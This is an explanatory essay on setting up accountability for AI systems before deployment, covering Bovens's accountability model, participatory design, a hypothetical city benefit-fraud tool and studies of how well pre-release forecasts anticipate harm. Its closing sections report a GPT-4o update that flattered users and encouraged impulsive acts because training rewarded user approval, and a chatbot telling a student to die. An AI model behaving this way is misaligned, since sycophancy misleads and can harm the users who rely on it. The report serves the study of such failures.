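# Setting up accountability before AI is built or deployed, when its effects cannot yet be judged

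## What does it mean to set up accountability before an AI system exists?

Accountability is a relationship in which a person or organisation must explain their conduct to others, who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Governments and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about loans, jobs, housing and welfare payments, but people often ask who is accountable for those decisions only after something has gone wrong. Setting up accountability in advance means deciding who will answer for a system, to whom, for what, and what will happen if their answer is poor, before the system's purpose, data and behaviour are fixed. The result is an accountability structure, a standing arrangement of specified duties, records, people entitled to ask questions, powers to act, and remedies.

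Some of the interest in setting up accountability early comes from participatory design, in which the people who will live with a technology help design it. The tradition began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions feared that computers would replace their members or make their jobs less skilled, and sought a say in how employers introduced them. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, single out mutual learning as a core principle, meaning that designers study how people currently work and those people learn what the technology could do. They apply the approach mostly to AI systems built on large existing models, because no community could afford to train such a model itself. Participants in these projects have to judge effects that may appear only after long use, and some researchers in the field conclude that accountability should be settled first.

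### Actor, forum and consequences

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that one could check. In his scheme, an actor, either a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor, professional body or group of citizens. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

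Under Bovens's definition, the actor must face possible consequences, but the forum need not impose any. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still often secure redress. A veto over the actor's decision also counts as a consequence. Publishing information does not meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consultation does not meet it either. A city that invites benefit claimants to a workshop and listens to them can still build what it likes, without having to justify its decision to them or face consequences from them.

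*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates the scheme with Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's powers. Under Clause 61, the barons were to elect twenty-five of themselves as a forum. If the king or his officials broke the charter, or wronged anyone, four of the twenty-five could go to him, state the offence and demand redress, backed by the threat of force. The barons fixed in advance who could complain and what would happen if the king ignored them, without having to predict which wrongs he would commit.

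An AI system is poorly suited to the role of actor, so Kun directs the forum's questions to a responsible party who answers for the system. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), an Alan Turing Institute guide for public bodies, explains that a statistical model is not responsible for a decision in the way an official is, which leaves a gap in accountability unless a person answers for each step. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) gives developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as examples of actors; courts, supervisors and auditors as examples of forums; and fines as an example of a consequence.

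Those forums do not include the people on whom an organisation uses the system. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) see this as a weakness. In *A relationship and not a thing*, they argue that a regulator that relies on companies to carry out its oversight tends to drift towards the companies' priorities. They would add the public as a third party that can hold the regulator to account, mostly through the courts. They also argue that the word "accountability" means little unless affected people have some formal way to demand changes to a system.

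Deciding who counts as affected by a system is harder before it exists. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), being harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person a place in the forum. Such claims can still be disputed, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that people who say a public policy damaged them must show that it did. A system that hasn't been built has not harmed anyone yet, so whoever sets up the forum has to choose its members on other grounds, such as that the system will make decisions about them whether they like it or not.

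### From the choice of problem to the latest update

Suppose a city pays housing benefit and wants to catch applicants who misstate their income. It plans to buy a tool that compares each new application with old ones and flags some for investigation. A flagged application is not refused, but payment waits until an investigator has looked at the file. The vendor is the developer and the city is the deployer. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The applicants are the affected people, though they will never use the tool.

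Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, divide the life of such a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. They distinguish the managers who commission the system and decide its purpose from the developers who build it and the users who make decisions with it. The approach comes from English administrative law, where a court reviewing an official's decision generally looks at how the official reached it rather than whether the outcome was right. The table applies their steps to the city and adds a row for updates.

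| Step | What someone decides in the city's case | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether to look for fraud, for honest mistakes, or for people who claim too little | City managers |
| Buying | What the city may inspect and what the vendor may keep secret | City managers and the vendor |
| Collecting and preparing data | Which past applications the tool learns from, and what counts as fraud in them | Developers |
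| Training | Which method to use, and which details of an application affect the result | Developers |
| Testing | Which errors to measure, and how many false flags to tolerate | Developers, with managers' approval |
| Deployment and use | How many files to flag each week, and whether an investigator may ignore a flag | Managers and investigators |
| Updating | When to retrain the tool, and who checks the new version | Developers and managers |
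| Audit and disclosure | Who examines the whole process, and who sees the findings | Managers and outside reviewers |

Design time lasts until testing ends. Much of what matters to an applicant becomes fixed in that period, some of it by people who would not think of themselves as making policy. If most of the old fraud cases come from the districts where investigators looked hardest, the tool may well send investigators back there, whatever the managers intended.

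Cobbe and colleagues expect people to move back and forth between the steps in the table, and the chain may begin well outside the city. The vendor may have built its tool on a general-purpose model, which can be used for many tasks its developer did not specify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists six stages in building and running such models: data collection, a first and a second round of training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring with updates. Different companies sometimes handle different stages, so another firm may have finished half the work before the city has written down its problem. Bovens calls the general difficulty "the problem of many hands": outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, and officials often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly.

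Updates make it unclear when design time ends. Under the AI Act, a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An update could, in effect, put the city's tool back into development while thousands of applicants are already subject to it.

One common precaution is to separate the people who do the work from those who check it. NIST's *Audience* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, recommends separating those who build and use models from those who test them. It puts all of these people in one audience and affected individuals and communities in a second, which informs the first. The second audience may propose limits on what a system does, but this role doesn't meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because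 informing people doesn't include the power to judge them.

### Before the event and after it

Writers on law and policy distinguish ex ante measures, which come before an event, from ex post measures, which come after it. Leslie calls the first kind "anticipatory accountability", which concerns the decisions a project team makes during design and development, and the second "remedial accountability", which concerns explanation and correction once the system is in use. He puts anticipatory accountability first, reasoning that a sound process can prevent harm, and treats remedial accountability as a necessary fallback.

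Setting up accountability before an AI system exists conflicts only partly with Bovens's view that accountability is retrospective, with actors accounting to a forum after the fact. Choosing training data is itself conduct, so a forum can question a developer about that choice months before the system flags any applicant. Bovens himself mentions parliamentary committees that make ministers justify their positions before meetings in Brussels and may force them to change those positions. He also expects people to adjust their conduct when they know they will be questioned. A forum, its powers and its right to see records can also exist before there is anything to explain. Leslie's remedial accountability depends on such preparation because it needs logs that the team has kept from the start of the project.

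### Forecasts and arrangements

The word "anticipatory" covers two distinct activities. One is forecasting, usually through an impact assessment, a document in which an organisation predicts a system's effects, typically before use, and lists the safeguards it plans. The other is deciding what people will record, who may question whom, who can stop the system and who will put things right, whatever the effects turn out to be.

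In the city's case, an assessment might correctly predict that the tool will flag too many people with irregular earnings, and the vendor might adjust the tool to fix that. But suppose that two years later, investigators with too many files stop reading them closely and treat each flag as proof. The assessment contains no remedy for this because nobody foresaw it. A log of the time spent on each file would expose the problem, provided that someone outside the department had the right to see the log and the power to suspend the tool.

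*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between alignment and accountability for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people intend, while accountability concerns what happens when it does not. The paper argues that only the institution around the model can provide accountability, however well the model behaves.

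An accountability arrangement can fail even when every forecast was correct. Staff may not keep the log, or reviewers may lack the time to read it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the term "paper tigers" for forums that have large formal powers but are unwilling or unable to use them.

An impact assessment can contain both a forecast and an arrangement for accountability. *Assembling Accountability*, by Moss, Watkins and colleagues, compares impact assessment in finance, the environment, human rights and privacy. According to the summary on We Count's page about it, the method is appealing because it combines an account of a system's harms with a way to identify who must remedy them. Leslie's version, the Stakeholder Impact Assessment, has a team assess its project when it formulates the problem, again before launch, and at intervals once the system is live. Before launch,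 the team must also publish the assessment and set a date for the next one. Setting that date adds an arrangement to the assessment's forecast, but a weak one, because the team largely reviews itself.

Accountability arrangements also need some foresight. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, which is often impractical, can overwhelm reviewers and puts the privacy of the people in the files at risk. Someone therefore has to guess in advance which records a forum will want. This takes less foresight than predicting the system's effects, because it only requires anticipating the questions people may ask, but a city that guesses badly will still have kept the wrong records.

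### What the city could settle before anyone builds the tool

The city could first decide who may refuse the tool. It might give a claimants' panel or the investigators' union a veto over the purchase, or over a single use such as passing flags to the police. It might instead let each applicant ask for a decision made without the tool. This individual right is weaker in one respect, because the city would still use the tool on everyone who does not know to ask.

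The next step is keeping records, which the contract with the vendor has to provide for. Cobbe and colleagues cite an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rules. They want managers to record why they commissioned a system, and developers to record which data they chose and which options they rejected. Once the system is in use, they insist on records of what staff do, since daily practice tends to depart from the written procedure. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reads Bovens as holding that such records support accountability when they help an actor give an account to a forum. The city would have to specify who may read them.

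It would also have to say who reviews the tool. The city's auditor might care about money saved, a court about legality, and a claimants' panel about how long innocent people waited for their rent. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, where different forums want different information and reach different verdicts on the same conduct. A claimants' panel would need paid time and independent technical help to question the vendor on roughly equal terms.

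A rule for stopping the tool needs a trigger, which is a result agreed in advance that obliges someone to act. For example, the city might require the head of the benefits office to switch the tool off if investigators clear more than nine in ten flagged applicants over three months. Only the review panel could then allow it back into use. The nine-in-ten threshold is arbitrary, and in a real agreement the parties would have to negotiate it, along with who counts the cleared applicants.

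The remaining question is who compensates an applicant who lost a flat while a mistaken flag held up the rent. The vendor and the city can each blame the other, since the city chose how many files to flag and the vendor chose the data. Bovens notes that courts and regulators often avoid the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation to account, without first establishing which official did what. The city could do the same in advance by promising to pay the applicant itself and specifying in the contract when it may recover the money from the vendor.

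## Why can people consulted at the design stage not judge an AI system's effects?

Claimants whom the city invites to discuss its fraud tool know a great deal about how the benefits office treats them now, but neither they nor the vendor can say how the tool will affect them in its third year of use. In *Does AI make PD obsolete?*, Bratteteig and Verne (2018) examined how this kind of uncertainty affects participatory design (PD) and asked which design decisions users can share in once a technology includes AI.

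An earlier paper, *Unpacking the Notion of Participation in Participatory Design*, described design as creating choices, selecting among them, making them concrete and evaluating them. Bratteteig and Verne discussed three points at which people can take part in designing AI. *Co-Designing with AI in Sight* (Aranda-Muñoz, Florin and colleagues, 2022) lists these as generating ideas, refining them and evaluating the result. Classic methods still help with generating ideas, as long as participants have a basic grasp of what AI can and cannot do. In a future workshop, for example, a group criticises its present situation and imagines a better one.

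Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, report three difficulties from Bratteteig and Verne's 2018 paper. Designers cannot foresee the effects of their own choices, because the causes lie deep in the statistical methods and training data. Participants cannot evaluate a design idea during a project, since its results appear only over time. Using a system may also train it, so users have to watch what they teach it. Bratteteig and Verne say all the new challenges arise because AI technologies change unpredictably over time. Hossain and Ahmed take them to say that AI makes participatory design obsolete, but the 2018 paper's abstract concludes that classic methods remain useful for parts of the process.

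Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, builds on the second difficulty. "AI Realism" is his name for the belief that AI is inevitable and part of the natural order. He credits Bratteteig and Verne with the observation that people often see AI's effects only after long deployment, a relative of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it does. His own addition is that participants should establish accountability structures first. Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

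1. People share fully in a design decision only if they can evaluate its results as well as propose and refine ideas.
2. Much of what an AI system does to people appears only after long use.
3. Design projects usually end before then.
4. Participants therefore cannot evaluate those effects while they still have a say in the design.
5. People exposed to effects they could not evaluate need a way to make someone answer for them.
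6. Participants should therefore establish accountability structures first.

The first four steps restate the difficulty that Bratteteig and Verne describe. The fifth is a principle of fairness that connects this difficulty to the last step, Gautam's recommendation. A reader could accept the first four steps and still reject the recommendation.

Gautam does not specify what the structure would contain, including the elements of Bovens's definition: who must answer, which forum may question them, what records the forum would see and what would happen if they answered poorly. He also does not explain how people in a design workshop, who seldom control the budget or the contract, could bind the organisation that does.

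His paper does propose a "labor accountability card", but the card records the human work of labelling data for an AI system, work that he argues AI Realism hides. A buyer could read the card before deployment because the labelling has already happened by then, but a claimant could not learn from it how the tool will treat her.

### Why the effects appear late

Hossain and Ahmed think that Bratteteig and Verne overstate the first difficulty. Bratteteig and Verne's 2018 paper equates machine learning with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. Hossain and Ahmed offer a counterexample, k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar old ones. If the city's vendor used this method, an investigator could show people the five old applications behind a flag, and anyone could see the resemblance. They are right that such a tool's decisions can be explained.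 But a claimant could understand perfectly why the tool flagged a file and still be unable to foresee its effects, such as how many files it will flag next year or what investigators will do with the flags.

One reason is that the tool itself changes. *How Does AI Challenge Design Practice?* (Olsson and Väänänen, 2023) describes AI systems as evolving by nature, unlike information systems that stay the same for years. Many models change only when the developer retrains them on newer data. In the city, that data would come from investigators, who find fraud only in the files they open, which are mostly those the tool flags. A retrained version would therefore rest on plenty of evidence about the kinds of applicant the old one already flagged and hardly any about the rest. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) classes reinforcing loops like this one as "emergent harms", which are hard to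 predict from a system's separate parts. Claimants who commented on the first version would not have seen the retrained one.

A chatbot that stores past conversations can change for each user without retraining. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which catalogues the effects of long chatbot use, notes that emotional bonds strengthen as the system draws on earlier exchanges. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, analysed 5.7 million summaries of Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found grief over discontinued AI companions among the harms. Nobody who tried a companion for an afternoon could have reported that grief, because it depends on an attachment and on a company's later decision. The harms they found also covered the risks experts had already listed, so experts had foreseen a good deal.

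The same version of a tool can also behave differently in different places. A tool trained on data from a city of salaried tenants may misjudge applicants in a resort town where half of them work seasonally. Settings change over time too. Researchers test a prototype in today's conditions, but people will use the product in conditions that nobody fully knows yet. *Evaluation of Prototypes and the Problem of Possible Futures*, a 2017 essay by Salovaara, Oulasvirta and Jacucci, calls this the "present–future gap". Its example is Classroom 2000, a 1990s project in which researchers tested a tablet-like note-taking application with university students. They found benefits, for instance for students who did not normally take notes, but they missed the distraction that networked phones and laptops now cause in lectures, because their prototype could do only one thing.

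People also adapt to a system. Gautam objects that AI requires people to adapt while staying inflexible itself, and he discusses clinicians in Denmark who had to adjust. A tool can be inflexible in this way and still change unpredictably. Retraining may alter which applicants the city's tool flags, while a tenant with an unusual lease still has to fit her circumstances into its categories. Advice centres might learn which answers trigger a flag and tell people how to phrase theirs, and the tool would then receive applications unlike any in its training data.

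Investigators might lose the ability to spot a false tenancy after two years of following the system's flags. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) calls such effects "asymptomatic" and describes workers' experience of losing skills through long use of AI. That evidence is qualitative and comes from one field of work, so it does not establish how fast skills decline or how common the problem is. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that long exposure to a chatbot can shift people's expectations and emotional judgement without their noticing. If so, asking those users after three years might reveal little more than asking them beforehand.

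Organisations find new uses for the systems they have bought. A manager in the city could later use the fraud flags to decide whose home to inspect or who waits longest for a larger flat. Participants in a workshop about fraud would have had no reason to discuss waiting lists. Users of general-purpose models choose the purpose in each conversation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) would require less evidence for a bounded tool that does an isolated task than for a persistent personal adviser. That seems sensible, but the same chatbot can serve as either, and a person may drift from one use to the other without the developer having planned it.

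Individual participants cannot see some of an AI system's effects. A claimant knows the tool flagged her, but cannot see whether it flags cleaners three times as often as clerks. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, encountered a version of this problem with 12 people in the UK who each helped design an AI agent to represent them in decisions about home energy. They filled in a survey about themselves, then corrected and tested a draft agent in an interview scheduled for an hour. Most came to think their agent represented them well.

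Fell then put the same five energy scenarios to the people and, separately, to their agents. Agreement between them was mixed, and the agents' answers were much more alike, decisive and abstract than the people's. Each participant had worked on only one agent, so none could see how similar the agents' answers were. Because there were only 12 participants, Fell ran no statistical tests, and the size of the effect is uncertain. He nevertheless concludes that participation may act as an "overtrust engine", making people more confident in a system while hiding how badly it fits them.

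Even someone with access to every record may be unable to tell what the tool caused. If evictions rise in the year the city adopts it, rising rents could be the reason. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty with chatbots, whose users are also exposed to many other personal and social influences, and adds that long-term studies of people are hard to run on a large scale. Investigators need a comparison group of similar people who were not subject to the system. The city no longer has such a group once it runs every application through the tool, so it would have to plan the comparison before launch.

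### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose the tool costs 1 applicant in 10,000 their home. Each applicant then has a 0.9999 chance of escaping that harm. If one applicant's luck does not affect another's, the chance that all *n* applicants in a pilot escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

A pilot of 1,000 applicants would have a 1 − 0.905, or about 9.5%, chance of including at least one case. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the city would need about 30,000 applicants. A workshop of 12 people would have a chance of about 1 in 830, even if all of them could use the finished tool.

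A pilot that finds no harm is therefore weak reassurance. If none of 1,000 applicants loses a home, the city can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the example's rate of 1 in 10,000. If the vendor then sells the tool to cities with a total of a million applicants, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 lost homes.

These figures overstate what the pilot can detect, because they assume that the harm happens before the pilot ends and that someone recognises it. If half the evictions came after the pilot closed, the city would need about 60,000 applicants. The figures also assume that nobody would have lost a home without the tool. If 1 applicant in 100 lost a home each year for other reasons, and the tool raised that to 1.01 in 100, the city would need about 16 million applicants with the tool and as many without it to detect the difference,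 which is more than any city has. This calculation uses the usual statistical standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

A pilot is much more likely to reveal a harm if the harm is concentrated in one group and the planners know which group it is. Suppose the harm falls entirely on the one applicant in a hundred who works for several employers at once. Within that group the rate is 1 in 100, and a pilot that recruited 300 of them would have a 95% chance of showing at least one case. This is a good argument for involving claimants and welfare advisers in planning a pilot. According to *Co-Producing AI* (2025), studies suggest that frontline users can uncover risks that developers alone may not see. An adviser who has spent years helping people with irregular wages might name the right group, but if she names the wrong one, a pilot that recruits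 300 people from it will probably miss the harm.

### What people can judge early

Besides forecasting, participatory designers build rough versions, act out future situations and keep changing a design once people use it. Hossain and Ahmed report that Bratteteig and Verne themselves recommended discussing possible futures to avoid designs with unwanted outcomes. This asks participants to say what they would refuse to live with, rather than to predict what will happen.

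People can judge some questions before a city buys anything. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists whether a system should exist, what public purpose it should serve and what conditions should attach to it. The answers depend heavily on people's values and on how things work now, and claimants know about both. A claimant can object without statistics to a rule that holds back someone's rent before any official has read the file. Fell's participants made such judgements before they had tested their agents. At first, they all preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, and there was distrust of agents supplied by interested parties such as energy companies. Some expected to allow an agent more independence as they came to trust it, so people may need to revisit even these early judgements.

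People can also contribute ideas for systems. Aranda-Muñoz and colleagues ran four online workshops of up to two and a half hours, in which 58 people used a deck of cards describing things AI can do, such as detecting anomalies, and concerns such as privacy. The groups produced concepts for AI products and services. This is only modest evidence about laypeople, because 50 of the 58 were students on courses in applied AI or big data, and nobody built the concepts. One group also complained that using the cards had led them towards solutions before they had worked out what the problem was.

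A prototype gives participants something specific to react to. One technique that Salovaara and colleagues include is the "Wizard-of-Oz" simulation, in which a person plays the part of a system that nobody has built. For example, a city employee could flag invented applications by hand and send volunteers the letters that flagged applicants would receive. The volunteers would learn whether they understood the letter and knew whom to call about it, but not how it feels to miss the rent. Salovaara and colleagues consider participatory design powerful for envisioning futures but say that it lacks a stage for testing them empirically. They also warn that researchers choose which features of the future to recreate, and may carefully test the wrong future.

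For the city's tool, the division might look like this:

| What claimants and investigators could judge | Earliest point | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the city should look for fraud in this way | Before buying | Their values and their knowledge of the benefits office |
| Whether payment may wait while a flag is open | Before buying | Their experience of late rent |
| Whether old cases marked as fraud were honest mistakes | Once the vendor has the data | A sample of past files |
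| Whether people understand the letter and can reply | With a mock-up | Their own reactions |
| Whether flags fall more heavily on some groups | In tests on old files, then again in use | Totals that no single applicant can see |
| Whether investigators treat flags as proof | After months of use | Records of daily practice |
| Whether the tool costs people their homes | After very many applications | Long follow-up and a comparison group |

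Participatory designers propose to keep designing because some effects appear only when a system is in use. Elmqvist and colleagues hold that nobody can finalise the design of an AI system up front, and that the people it affects must help to negotiate, monitor and adapt it. Hossain and Ahmed's version, "agile participatory design", involves users, activists and other stakeholders at several phases and allows only managers allied with these groups to approve a model for deployment. They offer this alliance as their answer to the problem of time. It might protect what participants asked for, but managers would still approve the model before its effects appear, and Hossain and Ahmed had not yet tested the method.

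Keeping the same people involved is difficult even before launch. *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (2022) describes a project on apps that introduce strangers to each other. The researchers held four design sessions but ran out of time before anyone could build a model. They needed a separate study with mostly new participants, and had to translate the first group's ideas for an activity that the first group did not join. The workshops in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) also had new participants each time. This brought in more views, but people from the first workshop missed later discussions they might have learned from.

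*Co-Producing AI* describes a wider pattern in which organisations consult people during a single phase and leave experts to define the problem and oversee the system after deployment. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review by Delgado and others, which found that most participation comes late in development, after developers have settled the core of the system. Claimants who joined the city's project at that point would have missed the decisions they were best able to judge. If the project then ended at launch, they would also have left before the flags affected anyone's rent.

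## How much do forecasts made before deployment miss?

Professionals might be expected to forecast better than the claimants in a workshop, who are amateurs. Some developers list a model's risks when they publish it, and companies listed on US exchanges describe their risks to investors every year. Researchers have compared both kinds of warning with harms reported in the news.

A forecast can omit a harm that happens or include one that never does. Suppose the city's vendor predicts ten harms from the fraud tool. Two of them occur, and so do three that the vendor did not predict. The vendor has missed three of the five harms that occurred, or 60%, and eight of its ten predictions were false alarms. False alarms matter because a vendor could avoid missing any harm by predicting every possible one, but the city would then not know what to prepare for.

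### What developers wrote on model cards

Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face often include a model card, a short document describing what the model does and where it may fail. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the site's 461,181 cards as of July 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out each mention of a risk and sort it into one of seven categories. They used the same method to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. On a sample of 50 risks, GPT-4o's sorting matched a person's 84% of the time.

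| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

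Developers' worries were reasonable, since the two categories they wrote about most account for about half of the incidents. Their forecasts fell furthest short on malicious use, mainly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one incident, swindlers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. One text-to-video model's card did include a warning that the model "outputs realistic faces", but Rao and colleagues consider this too vague to help anyone prevent a particular harm. They think experts neglect such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

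Academic researchers came closer on malicious use, which makes up 17% of the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection drawn from 43 published frameworks. Social, economic and environmental harm makes up 18% of the risks but only 4% of incidents. Such harm builds up slowly and newspapers seldom report it as single events, so the gap may not mean that researchers raised false alarms.

The developers' figures come from a small fraction of the cards. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the site's template. Other sections were also empty, which left 9,668 cards with real content, about 2% of the total, and many of these repeated one another. Most developers on the site therefore made no written forecast on their cards.

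The 4% for malicious use is also a share of what developers wrote, not the share of malicious harms they foresaw. A developer who gives ten warnings about bias and one about fraud has still foreseen fraud. Rao and colleagues did not match cards to incidents involving the same model. Most models on Hugging Face work with language, but some incidents involved quite different technology, such as a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray.

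### What companies told investors

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came closer to testing foresight. They checked whether a company had warned of a type of harm before an incident involving a system it provided or used. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a filing from before the incident with one from after it. Language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 warnings.

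For 55% of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of incident in its filings beforehand. Earlier filings covered 62% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or is attacked, but only 1% of social system harms, such as damage to democratic processes or to the supply of reliable information. Including warnings that first appeared after the incident raises coverage to 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms, but still leaves out half of all incidents.

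In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of harm in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings included no warning of this type of harm before or after.

The test is lenient. Almost half of the sampled matches that the researchers checked and judged valid relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even when the researchers counted warnings of any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no warning.

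The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm, but they also began listing many more AI risks after ChatGPT's release, and a longer list matches more incidents even if the company understands the risks no better. To test whether longer lists could explain the gap between kinds of harm, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance, 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms would have had earlier warnings. Only 1% of social system harms actually did, so the length of the lists alone cannot explain why companies so rarely warned of them.

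A company may foresee a risk and still not disclose it, because US law requires companies to disclose only the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Alphabet's lawyers could have predicted the Turkish outlets' losses exactly and left them out because they would cost Alphabet little. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of 150 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in so large a company. The comparison leaves out companies that did not sell shares to the public, such as OpenAI.

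Companies had warned of the type of harm before 58% of incidents involving AI systems they provided, but before only 24% of those involving systems they only deployed, as the city does with the systems it buys. Deployers may have relied on general warnings about defective products, or known less about the systems. The study cannot separate these explanations.

The two studies also differ on what people overlook. Developers wrote a great deal about discrimination but barely mentioned malicious use. In the filings, 58% of fraud incidents belonged to a disclosed type, compared with fewer than half of discrimination incidents. A plausible reason is that developers and company lawyers write for different readers. If so, a city that asked only one of them for a forecast would miss the harms that person leaves out.

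Neither study measures foresight directly. Their incidents come largely from the news, which is unlikely to cover a tenant who loses a flat after a mistaken flag. The databases also have no entries for predicted harms that never happened, so neither study can count false alarms. Harms that a company foresaw and prevented would likewise leave no incident to match with its warning.

### Two systems that disappointed in use

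Single cases allow a closer comparison, because someone made a specific claim about a specific system. In one case, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, supplied American hospitals with a model that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at their own medical centre.

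The Michigan researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

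Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 the company revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, as the health news site STAT reported that October. The 2021 figures describe the earlier version.

A hospital could have found this error before showing staff a single alert by running the model on its old records, much as the Michigan researchers did afterwards. The case is a reason not to rely on a vendor's figures from other places, but it also shows that some errors can be found before deployment. The city could likewise test its fraud tool on its own past applications if the contract allowed it.

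OpenAI made a different kind of mistake in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before release the company ran the model through standard sets of test questions, asked experienced staff to talk to it, checked it for dangerous uses and gave it to a small number of users. The standard tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

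Part of the trouble came from the model's training. OpenAI adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that score well on a mixture of signals, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new ratings, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial with users relied on similar evidence, including the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing the fault.

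None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The later account adds that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier.

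OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see from early use that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's forecast had failed, but the company could correct the flattery without having foreseen it, because it was watching the model in use, still had the old version and could switch every user back to it. The correction was quick partly because this fault showed within days. The same arrangements would have helped less with the gradual effects of long use. OpenAI alone also decided when the fault was bad enough to act on.

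### Were the harms foreseen and ignored?

Perhaps people often do see harm coming, and those in charge go ahead anyway. Better forecasts would then change little.

OpenAI's account gives this explanation some support. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable results from tests and users, which it has since called the wrong decision. It had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

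But according to OpenAI, none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A manager who took their unease seriously would have had reason to delay the update but would not have known what to look for. This is also OpenAI's account of its own conduct, and outsiders cannot check how firmly anyone objected. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' impressions block a release even when the measurements look good.

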